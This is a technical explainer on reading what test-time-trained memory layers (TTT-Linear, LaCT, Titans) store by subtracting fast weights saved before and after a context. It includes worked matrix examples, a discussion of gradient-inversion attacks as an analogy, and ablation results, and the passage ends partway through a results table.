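# Reading what a test-time-trained memory network has stored by comparing its weights before and after use

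## Memory held in weights, and what comparing them could show

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them through gradient steps, each of which changes the weights slightly in the direction that would reduce the network's error on an example. In most language models, the weights stay fixed after training, and the model stores information from the text it is processing in temporary vectors computed from that text.

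Test-time training removes this separation. Certain layers contain a small extra network, the memory network, whose weights are updated by gradient steps while the model reads. Such a layer stores what it retains of a text as a change in those weights. Subtracting a copy of the weights saved before the text from a copy saved after it gives the memory difference ΔW, an ordinary block of numbers. The question is whether a person can break ΔW down into the individual pieces of information in the text, and check that the breakdown is correct.

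Layers are built this way to reduce computation on long texts. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, stores two vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read and compares each new token with the whole store. Recurrent layers compress the text into a state of fixed size, so each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets, but a small state limits how much they can retain. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed making the fixed-size state a model in its own right and each update a step of training. They argued that training already compresses enormous amounts of text into the weights of language models, which is the kind of compression a long context needs.

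Weights that change this quickly have an older name, fast weights. The idea dates to the 1980s, according to the history in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). The model's remaining weights are called slow weights. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the usual division of training into two nested loops. The inner loop updates the fast weights on each sequence, both during training and at inference, when the model is in use. The outer loop is ordinary training, which learns the slow weights. These stay fixed at inference.

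### One token, step by step

By the time a token reaches a given layer it is a vector x, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layer multiplies x by three slow matrices, θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, to get three new vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. The memory network f, with its current fast weights W, takes the key and produces a guess at the value. The inner loss measures how wrong the guess is:

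ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

One gradient step then changes the fast weights, with η as the step size:

W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old)

This change is the write operation. Finally, the layer runs the query through the updated network and passes the output, f(q; W_new), to the rest of the model. This read operation does not change the weights.

As an example of a write, let the memory be a 2×2 matrix W of zeros, with f(k) = Wk, and let the key be (1, 0) and the value (3, −1). The memory's initial guess is (0, 0). With η = 1/4, the gradient step puts (1.5, −0.5) into the first column of W and leaves the second column at zero. A query equal to the key now returns (1.5, −0.5), half the value. Writing the same pair again brings the answer to (2.25, −0.75), because the step is proportional to the remaining error. Subtracting the memory's current prediction from the value before writing is called the delta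 rule. After the second write, a query at right angles to the key, (0, 1), returns (0, 0), and a query in between, (0.6, 0.8), returns a smaller multiple of the value, (1.35, −0.45). The output depends on how closely the query resembles earlier keys, since the memory has no addresses to look up.

People commonly describe all this as storing key-value pairs for later retrieval, though researchers at NVIDIA dispute that reading.

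Keys and values have no preset meaning. The outer loop determines what they represent by training θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q to predict the next token, backpropagating the error through the inner gradient steps. In Sun and colleagues' design, the key and value have fewer dimensions than x, so part of each token never reaches the memory. Anyone reading ΔW therefore has to interpret representations that the model learned for prediction. There may be no single key for "registry number", and a value is a list of numbers that only later layers turn into a prediction about words.

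### The designs that supply the evidence

Most of the relevant experiments use one of four memory designs, or a simpler relative of them.

| Design | Memory network | Inner loss | When it writes | Added to the plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | one square matrix | squared error | in groups of 16 tokens | step size computed from each token |
| TTT-MLP | two layers, the inner one four times as wide as the input | squared error | in groups of 16 tokens | step size computed from each token |
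| LaCT | three matrices | negative dot product | every 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in language models | reshaped gradient, rescaled weights |
| Titans | one or more layers | squared error | every token, with gradients computed in chunks | momentum and forgetting |

Sun and colleagues introduced TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP and trained them inside models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In both, f also adds its input back to a normalised version of the network's output, so even the "linear" memory is not quite the matrix of the worked case. Sun and colleagues proved that a simplified linear design, with no normalisation, starting weights of zero, every gradient computed at those starting weights, and a step size of one half, is equivalent to linear attention. Linear attention is a well-known layer that keeps a running sum of key-value products. Because of this equivalence, experiments on linear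 attention and similar matrix memories are relevant here.

The resemblance does not extend to the full TTT-Linear. Moving from the stripped-down version to the full one lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.23 to 11.09 in a 125-million-parameter model. The largest single gain, 1.70 points, came from updating the weights every 16 tokens instead of computing all 2,048 gradients from the starting weights. With frequent updates, each write depends on earlier ones, which helps the model predict text but makes ΔW harder to separate into individual writes.

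LaCT, short for Large Chunk Test-Time Training, updates its fast weights less often. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) observed in *Test-Time Training Done Right* that layers with small, frequent updates often use less than 5% of a graphics processor's capacity. LaCT instead processes chunks of 2,048 to a million tokens, which lets the fast weights grow to as much as 40% of the model's parameters. The layer treats the tokens in a chunk as an unordered set, and ordinary attention over a sliding window handles the order of recent tokens.

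Two further design choices in LaCT affect how its weights can be read. First, its loss, −f(k)·v, is lower when the memory's output points in the direction of the value. The loss involves no prediction error, so the write does not fade out when the memory already gives the right answer. Second, the best-performing form of the layer passes the gradient through Muon, an optimiser that gives all the independent directions in a gradient matrix roughly equal strength, and then rescales the weights to a fixed length. If a thousand tokens in a chunk push the weights one way and three tokens push them another, Muon makes the two directions enter the memory at about the same size. The magnitude of a component in ΔW is therefore poor evidence of how much text produced it.

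Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, start from the squared-error loss and add two mechanisms. With W for the memory's weights, their update is:

W_t = (1 − α_t) W_(t−1) + S_t

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t)

The gradient in the second line is called surprise, and it is large when the token's value is far from what the memory predicts. θ_t is the step size, and η_t is the fraction of earlier surprise that carries over, which makes S_t a form of momentum. The forgetting rate α_t ranges from 0, which keeps everything in the memory, to 1, which clears it. The layer computes θ_t, η_t and α_t from the incoming token.

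Momentum and forgetting both complicate subtracting the old weights from the new. With momentum, the gradient from one token keeps changing the weights for many tokens afterwards. Forgetting shrinks the starting weights along with everything written since. If α were 0.001 throughout a text of 1,000 tokens, only about 37% of the starting weights would remain, and ΔW would contain a scaled-down negative copy of them, unrelated to the text's content. Two experiments on "a Titans memory" may also use different architectures, because the original description left some details open. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplemented the design partly to settle those details.

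End-to-end test-time training, another family of methods, uses the model's next-token prediction error in the inner loop instead of a key-value loss. Comparing its fast weights before and after use still gives a ΔW, but there is no stored value to compare the memory's output with.

### A new difference for every context

The fast weights do not start from zero. They start from W_0, a set of values that the outer loop learns and that every sequence shares. Sun and colleagues found that learning W_0 made training much more stable. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, state the rule that follows for use: between sequences, the fast weights reset to their learned starting values. Each context C therefore has its own memory difference,

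ΔW(C) = W_after(C) − W_0

and the same text, read by the same model from the same start, gives the same ΔW apart from rounding.

Resetting the weights is a convention that designers don't have to follow. In *MoNe*, Cho, Chae and colleagues (2026) attach memory networks to a frozen Transformer, keep the final fast weights after a document, and reuse them for several questions or extend them with new text. Subtraction still works there, with the weights from before the first segment as the baseline.

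In the 760-million-parameter LaCT model that Cai and colleagues trained, one context changes about 42 million numbers. The model has 24 layers, each with four memory heads, which are separate memory networks working side by side. Each network consists of three 384-by-384 matrices, for a total of 96 networks and 288 matrices. In the main design that Cai and colleagues propose, all the layers instead write to one shared memory, so a single ΔW would mix contributions from every layer.

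ΔW can also miss part of the input. Their language models read sequences of 32,768 tokens in eight chunks but do not write the last chunk to memory, because no later chunk would read it. The final 4,096 tokens therefore leave no trace in the memory, and sliding-window attention handles them instead. Some designs keep momentum buffers beside the fast weights. Others keep both a master copy of the weights, which accumulates updates, and a rescaled copy, which is used for reading and so determines the layer's output. Computing ΔW then requires choosing one of the two copies.

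### From comparing models to comparing memories

Research that compares two versions of a network is called model diffing. According to the LessWrong page *model diffing*, the phrase first appeared in a post on the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and Anthropic's interpretability team later popularised it. The analogy is with software, where a reviewer looks only at the lines that changed since the last version. The Alignment Forum post *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why* uses the term more narrowly, for the study of the internal changes made by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of data. The post argues that because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes, the change should be easier to understand than the whole model.

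A memory difference is also a difference between two sets of weights, one derived from the other by gradient steps. However, the same tools need to be adapted before they can be used on it.

Fine-tuning produces one lasting change that researchers can study for months, but a test-time-trained memory changes with every text and loses that change when it is reset. A method that needs lengthy fitting for each weight difference is therefore of little use here. However, an experimenter can generate thousands of memory differences in an afternoon and know exactly which text caused each one, whereas a fine-tuning set may be large, mixed or secret.

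The inputs also differ. Both versions of a fine-tuned model accept text, so anyone can ask each the same question and compare the answers. A memory network accepts a query vector and returns another vector, and interpreting that output requires running the rest of the model or training some kind of decoder. A researcher could also feed the network vectors that the slow weights would never produce, and so report behaviour that never occurs in use.

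The number of parts to compare also differs. A fine-tuned model is a single model with one set of behaviours, while a context's effect may lie in a single memory head or be spread thinly over 96 of them. The argument that fine-tuning makes a small, targeted change has no clear counterpart for memory, because a novel written into memory is not a narrow topic, and a Titans layer may forget most of its starting weights while processing it.

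One popular diffing tool is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for the internal activity of two models. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team described how a base model and its fine-tuned version share some of these features, while others belong to only one of them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, applied a variant to ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including some trained on false facts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare checkpoints from a model's original training, which is the closest published work to comparing one network before and after a series of updates. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on a test-time-trained memory before and after a context. The amount of training data required may be part of the reason.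 Each crosscoder in *Crosscoding Through Time* was trained on about 400 million tokens, over ten thousand times the length of a 32,768-token context, so training a new one for every ΔW is impractical. A usable version would have to learn one dictionary that works for many contexts.

### Four tests of a readable difference

"Readable" can mean several things, and a method may succeed in one sense but fail in another. Suppose that, in the middle of a long document, a model reads "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483," a sentence from the experiments in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Someone then has only W_0 and the fast weights at the end of the document.

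*Decoding* tests whether a probe can recover the code from ΔW. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal numbers. This test is the easiest to pass and establishes the least, because ΔW is computed from the text, and a powerful enough probe may extract facts that the language model itself never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that probing found many kinds of information in networks between 2016 and 2019, and they warn that researchers must still consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. A fair decoding test uses documents the probe has not seen and checks that the same probe fails when the labels are random.

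The model's own answers cannot reliably replace a probe. Wang and colleagues wrote single statements like the one about the wharf, about 11 tokens on average, into selected weights of Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary language model with no built-in memory network. After plain gradient steps on the text, the model answered 1.5% of direct questions about the statements correctly. When they tied each statement to an identifier during writing and named that identifier in the prompts, accuracy rose to 75.6%. Because they changed both the writing and the prompts, the result does not prove that the first set of weights already contained the codes. It does show that a wrong answer can have at least two causes: the fact was never stored, or the model cannot retrieve it. Looking at ΔW directly is one way to tell which.

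*Separation* is the question of whether ΔW splits into parts that correspond to separate items, one for the wharf and others for its neighbours. Any matrix can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the parts also have to mean something. The wharf's part should be recognisable when the same sentence appears in a different document, and it should not also encode parts of the next paragraph. Architecture makes a large difference. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a sparse memory in which each token reads and changes only a few entries of a large table, so items start out partly separated. In the dense networks of the TTT, LaCT and Titans designs, a single write can alter every weight.

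*Removal* tests whether the wharf's part of the fast weights causes the model to recall the code. The experimenter subtracts that part, lets the model continue, and asks for the code again. The model should fail on that question and still answer questions about everything else in the document. It should also keep its general knowledge, which a set of unrelated questions can check. Wang and colleagues used 100 such questions, on arithmetic, general knowledge, language and time, to look for damage from their own writing procedure. For a memory network, questions about other facts from the same text are a more demanding test, because those facts share the same few matrices.

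An experimenter can delete the wharf sentence from the document and rerun the memory network from W_0 to get the fast weights that would have resulted without it. Doing the same for a fine-tuned model requires a new training run. The rerun may not give the same weights as subtracting the sentence's write from the final weights, because every later write started from weights that already contained the sentence. The size of the difference measures how entangled the stored items are.

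*Prediction* requires a description in words, made from ΔW alone, that is correct on cases its maker did not see. Someone might write "the memory links place names to registry codes" and then predict how the model will answer questions about a wharf, a pier and a lighthouse. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that model diffing has no established criteria for judging such descriptions, and they propose generalisation as one. They also found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a method built on sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable features inside the network. A description drawn from ΔW also has simpler alternatives, since one can often question the model or read the document. Reading the weights is worth the trouble when the document is gone,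 or when the aim is to find out which parts of it the memory kept.

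## What the weight difference is made of

The simplest memory network is a single matrix W that returns Wk for a key k. With LaCT's dot-product loss, −v·Wk, the gradient is −v kᵀ. Here v kᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Each gradient step adds η v kᵀ to the weights, so after T tokens the memory difference is

ΔW = η_1 v_1 k_1ᵀ + η_2 v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + η_T v_T k_Tᵀ

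Multiplying this by a query gives

ΔW q = η_1 (k_1·q) v_1 + η_2 (k_2·q) v_2 + … + η_T (k_T·q) v_T

A query returns the sum of all the values, each scaled by how well its key matches the query. This is the running sum used in linear attention. The order of the tokens doesn't affect the sum, and deleting a token removes exactly one term, provided the remaining keys and values stay the same.

A squared-error loss changes the terms but keeps the form. With a factor of ½ in front of the loss, so that a step size of 1 fully corrects the answer for a key of length 1, the write becomes η (v − Wk) kᵀ. This is the delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains as one step of a regression. Yang and colleagues proved by induction, in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), that the result is still a sum of products with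 the original keys:

ΔW = η_1 u_1 k_1ᵀ + … + η_T u_T k_Tᵀ

The corrected values u replace the original ones. For a memory that starts from learned weights W_0, each corrected value is

u_t = v_t − W_0 k_t − [η_1 (k_1·k_t) u_1 + … + η_(t−1) (k_(t−1)·k_t) u_(t−1)]

u_t contains the token's value, minus what the starting weights W_0 return for its key, minus a share of every earlier item with a similar key, so even the first token's write depends on W_0.

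### Two pairs in one matrix

A memory with a 2×2 weight matrix can show how these formulas affect what can be read from the weights. The example starts from W_0 = 0 and uses a step size of 1. It stores key k_1 = (1, 0) with value v_1 = (1, 0), and key k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) with value v_2 = (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and they overlap, with k_1·k_2 = 0.6. The table lists each matrix row by row.

| Write rule | ΔW | Answer to k_1 | Answer to k_2 |
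|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule | [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]] | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, k_2 first | [[1, 0], [0, 0.8]] | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.64) |

Under the additive rule, each key returns its own value plus 0.6 times the other value. The delta rule stores the latest pair exactly but makes the earlier pair less accurate, so the order of the text now matters.

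The obvious way to break down such a matrix is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products with mutually perpendicular directions, each scaled by a singular value. For the additive ΔW, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. The output directions, or left singular vectors, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, equal mixtures of the two stored values. The matching input directions are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), and neither is a key. The decomposition could not have returned both keys, because its input directions are always perpendicular and the keys were not.

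The delta-rule matrix is easier to misread. Its output directions are (0, 1) and (1, 0), with sizes 1 and 0.8, and they exactly match the stored values. But the input direction paired with (1, 0) is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to k_2 and is not k_1. Anyone who checked only the values would conclude that the method had worked. The output directions match the values only because the two values are perpendicular and the step size is exactly 1.

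Removing the first item from the same matrix takes more than subtracting its write, v_1 k_1ᵀ. The subtraction leaves [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]], but rerunning the memory without the first pair gives [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. The results differ because the second write included a correction for the first, and the subtraction leaves that correction in place. Querying with k_2 therefore returns (−0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1).

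### Memories with more than one layer

Most of these memory networks have several layers. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last layer keeps the sum-of-products form if it is a plain matrix W with no bias (a constant vector added to the output). The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the network's output is W φ(x).

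The proof needs only the chain rule. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is the gradient at the output, ∂ℓ/∂f, times φ(k)ᵀ. Write g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f, which equals η v for the dot-product loss and η (v − f(k)) for squared error. One step then adds g φ(k)ᵀ, and repeating the step for every token gives

W_T = W_0 + g_1 φ_0(k_1)ᵀ + g_2 φ_1(k_2)ᵀ + … + g_T φ_(T−1)(k_T)ᵀ

φ has subscripts because the earlier layers also change. The network computes the first key's features with its hidden weights from before the first write, but it computes the features of a query at the end with its hidden weights from after the last write. A query identical to an old key can therefore produce different features from those the memory stored for that key.

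Liu and colleagues showed that momentum preserves this form and only multiplies each g_t by a number that depends on how long ago the write happened. If a constant fraction μ of each update carries over to the next, the multiplier is 1 + μ + μ² + … + μ^(T−t). With μ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 for the last token, about 6.9 for a token ten places earlier, and close to 10 for much older tokens. A sentence near the end of the text can therefore look ten times weaker in ΔW than an identical sentence near the beginning, because most of its effect is still in the momentum buffer. The reweighting is exact for a given series of gradients, but momentum also changes the weights at which the layer computes later gradients.

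These NVIDIA researchers dispute that a test-time-trained memory stores and retrieves pairs. They use the theorem to argue that the inner loop instead mixes queries, keys and values as an attention layer does. The algebra alone can't settle the dispute, because Irie and colleagues derived the same kind of sum for ordinary training in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) and describe it as a key-value memory that holds the entire training experience. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained model uses the terms as recallable items, such as those in which Liu and colleagues reversed the direction of the inner gradient.

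The result by Irie and colleagues also covers the hidden layers. For any matrix that gradient descent trains, anywhere in a network, each step adds an outer product of an error signal and the matrix's input. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, write this out for a memory network of any depth, with h as the input to a layer and δz as the gradient that backpropagation delivers at its output:

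ΔW_t = α_t ΔW_(t−1) − η_t δz_t h_tᵀ

In this equation, α_t is the fraction of earlier writes that the layer keeps, whereas Titans uses the same letter for the fraction it discards.

A hidden layer's write is thus as simple in shape as any other, but its content is harder to interpret because δz has passed backwards through the later layers and depends on their weights at that moment. Hu (2026) points out in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that this holds even for the dot-product loss, which contains no prediction error, because the hidden gradient still contains the value multiplied by the current last-layer weights. The same sentence therefore changes the hidden layers' weights differently at two points in a document. Loo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the last layer starts at zero, so no gradient reaches the hidden layers at the first token and that token's first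 write stores nothing in them.

TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP fall outside the theorem by Liu and colleagues because both normalise the network's output before computing the loss. Hu showed that each write to TTT-Linear's matrix is still an outer product with the key, but the other factor is no longer v − Wk. It comes from the error between the normalised prediction and the target, v − k. Backpropagating this error through the normalisation removes its average and nearly all of its component along the current normalised prediction, then divides it by the prediction's spread. Someone looking for the stored value in that factor would find v − k with some directions missing and a scale that depends on the weights at the time.

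### The missing list of terms

Anyone who has the text can avoid most of these difficulties by running the memory again and recording each layer's error signal and input at every write. This record is complete because Loo and colleagues' equation gives each layer's ΔW from it by addition and decay, however nonlinear the network is. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) proposes keeping such a record in place of the trained matrix, as a database that grows with each example.

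Each 384-by-384 matrix in the LaCT model that Cai and colleagues trained holds 147,456 numbers. The seven chunks of a full-length text that reach it make 28,672 products, each built from two vectors of 384 numbers. That is about 22 million numbers, roughly 150 times as many as the matrix holds. Someone with only ΔW has to recover all of these vectors from the 147,456 numbers in it.

Without further assumptions, the stored keys and values cannot be recovered from ΔW, and only part of the reason is that ΔW contains too few numbers. If the values are the columns of a matrix V and the keys are the columns of K, then ΔW = V Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix Q, the factors VQ and Q⁻¹Kᵀ have the same product, so different keys and values can produce the same ΔW. In the two-pair memory, the delta-rule ΔW is the sum of the outer products of the original keys with corrected values, (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1).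 It is also the sum of the outer products of the original values with altered keys, (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). Both sums give the same four entries, so ΔW alone cannot distinguish between them.

Security researchers have studied the same problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send a server their gradients while keeping their data private. A gradient for a batch of examples is a sum of products of error signals and inputs, and an attacker wants the inputs. Dimitrov and colleagues showed in *SPEAR* (2024) that exact recovery is possible for layers followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The attack proceeds in steps:

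1. A singular value decomposition supplies one arbitrary pair of factors, which differs from the true pair by an unknown mixing matrix Q.
2. The ReLU makes about half the entries of the true error signals exactly zero, so the attack searches for mixtures with that many zeros.
3. This fixes Q except for the order and scale of its columns. The order is harmless.
4. The gradient of the layer's bias is the plain sum of the error signals, and it fixes the scale.

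The guarantee requires the batch to be no larger than the dimensions of the layer, but in practice the limit is lower. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports tests of a faster version of the attack on small photographs. With a layer 200 neurons wide, it recovered 95% of batches of 20 images almost perfectly, but only 25% of batches of 30. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150 and between 7% and 77% of batches of 210, depending on the optimiser. The attack also worked on weight differences accumulated over many gradient steps, the case closest to ΔW. After 15 passes over 150 images in mini-batches of 30, it produced good though not always pixel-perfect copies for 92% of batches.

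These were image classifiers, and two of the attack's conditions fail for a typical memory network. The memory networks in TTT-MLP and LaCT use smooth activation functions, which do not produce many exact zeros, and a chunk of 4,096 tokens is more than ten times the width of the 384-column matrix it goes into. The general lesson still applies to memory networks. A sum of products becomes readable when an additional constraint, usually sparsity, rules out every other way of splitting it. For memory networks, learned sparse dictionaries might provide that constraint.

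### Old values that stay behind

Suppose a document gives the registry code of Korvustre Wharf as GC-483 and a later paragraph corrects it. With additive writes, the memory holds the old and new codes at equal strength if the text states them equally often, though a reader of ΔW would want to find only the new one.

The delta rule does better, but slowly when the step size is small. Hu worked out the case in which the memory writes an old value r times and then a new value r times, always with the same key of length 1, starting from zero. Each write multiplies the current answer by 1 − η and adds η times the value. After the old writes the answer is (1 − q) v_old, where q = (1 − η)^r. After the new ones it is

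(1 − q)(q·v_old + v_new)

With η = 0.04 and r = 10, q is about 0.66. The memory then returns roughly 0.22 of the old value plus 0.34 of the new one, so the old value is still about two-thirds as strong as the new one. Each value would have to be written 57 times for that ratio to fall below a tenth. For keys that don't have unit length, the quantity that matters is η‖k‖² rather than η. Hu measured it in a TTT-Linear model with 760 million parameters, and its typical value ranged from about 0.001 to 0.042 across layers, so a step of 0.04 is near the top of that range.

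Even with those measurements, the formula can't be used to predict how TTT-Linear behaves. It holds only for the plain rule, with identical keys and one update per token, and TTT-Linear meets none of these conditions. Hu makes the same reservation and notes that measuring how fast a trained model revises a fact would require a test in which a fact explicitly changes.

ΔW can also lose all trace of a value that was once written, because updates can cancel when they are summed. With a step size of 1, the old value contributes v_old kᵀ, its correction contributes (v_new − v_old) kᵀ, and the total is v_new kᵀ. The log of writes still records that the document once gave another code, but no decoding method could recover that code from ΔW. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) states that linear layers trained by gradient descent never forget, in the sense that every past input keeps its term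 in the sum, although access to it may be lost. That is true of the list of terms, but not necessarily of the matrix they add up to.

### Starting weights that shrink

Forgetting in a Titans memory also fades the starting weights. Leaving momentum aside, Behrouz and colleagues give the weights after T tokens as

W_T = β_T W_0 − [θ_1 (β_T/β_1) ∇ℓ_1 + … + θ_T (β_T/β_T) ∇ℓ_T]

where β_t is the product of all the factors 1 − α up to token t, and θ_t is the step size. In the earlier example, with α = 0.001 for 1,000 tokens, β_T is the 37% of the starting weights that remains, so the usual subtraction W_T − W_0 returns the writes plus −0.63 W_0.

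This residue can mislead a comparison between texts, because it is nearly the same matrix for any two documents of similar length. If W_0 is large compared with the writes, the memory differences for a novel and a tax form will look alike. The remedy is to subtract the part of the starting weights that survives:

ΔW_corrected = W_T − β_T W_0

This correction requires one extra number per memory, the running product β_T, which the layer can record as it processes the input. Estimating β_T afterwards from how much of W_0 seems to remain in W_T is less reliable, because every squared-error write contains a −W_0 k_t term and so removes some of W_0 on its own. The writes are still unequally faded after the correction. In this example, the first token's write remains at 37% of its original size and the last token's at full size.

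Other designs need a different baseline or none. Loo and colleagues store W_0 and ΔW separately and apply forgetting only to ΔW, so plain subtraction is correct for their memory. LaCT has no forgetting rate, but its rescaling shrinks the old contents whenever new ones arrive, so the weights can't be written as a simple sum over the text, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Two ways around this are to record the scale factors, since each rescaling only multiplies parts of the matrix by known numbers, or to compare the master copies of the weights.

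### Chunks and orthogonalised updates

A chunked layer computes the gradients for all the tokens in a chunk at the weights the chunk started with, so none of these tokens affects another's write. With plain gradient steps, the weight change over a chunk is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' gradients, even in the hidden layers. The dependence on earlier writes, which makes ΔW hard to separate, remains only between chunks.

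When updates are computed in chunks, ΔW depends on where the chunk boundaries fall. If both pairs of the two-pair memory arrive in one chunk, the delta rule computes both errors against an empty memory and produces the additive matrix [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. With a boundary between them, it produces [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]. Chunking also changes the effect of repetition. Sixteen writes of the same pair with a step size of 0.04 bring the answer to 48% of the value if the memory updates after each one, but to 64% if all sixteen share a chunk, because each update is then computed without the effect of the others.

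Designers also choose how to weight the tokens inside a chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* introduces a chunked layer, E²-TTT, with a formula for each token's final weight that combines its step size with all the momentum and forgetting that follow it. Over a sequence of 65,536 tokens, the formula matched a token-by-token calculation to within two parts in a million, so it accurately describes how each token contributes to ΔW in this design. LaCT weights tokens by step size alone and averages the momentum over the chunk. The weighting affects what the model can recall. A version of E²-TTT trained with momentum and forgetting averaged over each chunk scored 6.8% on one test of finding a hidden item in 8,000-token texts, compared with 95.4% for the original, though it predicted ordinary text about equally well.

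Muon distorts the update more, because it acts on the products after they have been summed. As *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) explains, it takes the singular value decomposition of an update, U S Vᵀ, and discards the singular values S, leaving U Vᵀ. This enlarges small components the most. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) examines this effect in a memory made of weighted outer products.

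Orthogonalizing the additive matrix of the two-pair memory gives [[0.95, −0.32], [0.32, 0.95]]. With this matrix, k_1 returns (0.95, 0.32) instead of (1, 0.6). This reduction in crosstalk may be part of Muon's appeal for a crowded memory. But if the chunk contains the first pair a hundred times and the second pair once, the update is roughly [[1, −0.006], [0.006, 1]], and both singular values are still 1.

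When all the singular values in a decomposition are equal, any set of perpendicular directions fits equally well. A singular value decomposition of a single, exactly orthogonalised chunk update therefore cannot show which directions the text used. Over several chunks, the singular values of ΔW can differ again, but they reflect how far the chunks agree more than how much text contributed to each direction.

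For LaCT, Liu and colleagues write the last layer as a sum over tokens, applying Muon to each token's product separately. This would be valid only if orthogonalising a sum gave the same result as orthogonalising its parts and adding them, and the two-pair memory is a counterexample. Each product there already has size 1, so orthogonalising them one by one changes nothing and their sum is [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], while orthogonalising the sum gives the different matrix above. The theorems for plain gradient descent and for momentum are unaffected, but with Muon, ΔW splits exactly into chunks but not into tokens. Saving the gradients before Muon acts on them would preserve their relative sizes. In versions of LaCT with momentum, the momentum buffer already holds a sum of those gradients in which older ones count for less.

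### A difference that needs its starting point

For a single-matrix memory, the change in the output for a query q is ΔW q, whatever W_0 was. In a memory with a nonlinearity, the change also depends on W_0. Suppose a memory has one hidden neuron, which outputs ReLU(wx), and the context raises w by 1. If w started at 1, the output for x = 2 goes from 2 to 4. If w started at −3, the output was 0 and stays 0.

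The sign of ΔW can also be a matter of convention. Hu proved that, for a dot-product loss and a bias-free last layer, one can simultaneously negate the last layer's starting weights, the direction of the gradient steps and the slow matrix that reads the memory's output. This flips the sign of the last layer's ΔW but leaves the model's output unchanged. The sign of a component of ΔW therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the rest of the model reads that component.

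It is safer to compare what the two networks do. *RoboDemo* (2026), a system for robot manipulation with a two-layer memory network, builds this into the layer: for each query it subtracts the answer of the initial network from the answer of the current one, so that an unwritten memory contributes exactly zero. Loo and colleagues make a similar subtraction, which they call centring. In the notation used above, the difference in answers is

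W_T φ_T(q) − W_0 φ_0(q) = ΔW φ_T(q) + W_0 [φ_T(q) − φ_0(q)]

where W is the last layer. The term ΔW φ_T(q) contains the stored products from Liu and colleagues' theorem, each weighted by its match with the query. The other term comes from the hidden layers: the context has changed the features, and the original last layer responds to the change. Information there does not appear in the last layer's ΔW at all, and it has no expansion into one contribution per token, because the hidden writes act through a nonlinearity. A study that decomposes only the last layer should therefore report how large this remainder is for the queries the model actually produces.

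The remainder vanishes if the inner loop updates only the last layer. The features then stay fixed, so φ_T equals φ_0 and the whole effect of the context is in one sum of products. This restriction does not necessarily make the model worse. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a LaCT language model, perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93.

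## Interventions on trained memory layers

Reading ΔW assumes that the model depends on it, so that predictions get worse if the fast weights stay at W_0, and that it holds key-value pairs the model can retrieve. A model could depend heavily on ΔW without retrieving anything from it. For example, the fast weights might only track the topic and style of a text, which could improve every prediction a little. Researchers have tested both assumptions by altering the inner loop and measuring the effect on the model's output. So far the evidence for dependence is much stronger than the evidence for retrieval.

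### Switching the writes off

The simplest test of whether a trained model depends on ΔW is to set the inner gradients to zero and leave the slow weights unchanged, so that ΔW stays at zero however long the text is. Hu ran this test, along with several other changes to the inner loop, on the released TTT-Linear models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hu scored every condition on the same 100,303 tokens of *War and Peace*, in 49 windows of 2,048 tokens, and reset the fast weights between windows.

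| Change to the inner loop | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Memory's own prediction removed from the update | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| The same, with each token's gradient rescaled to its original length | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No writes | 54.18 | 50.56 |
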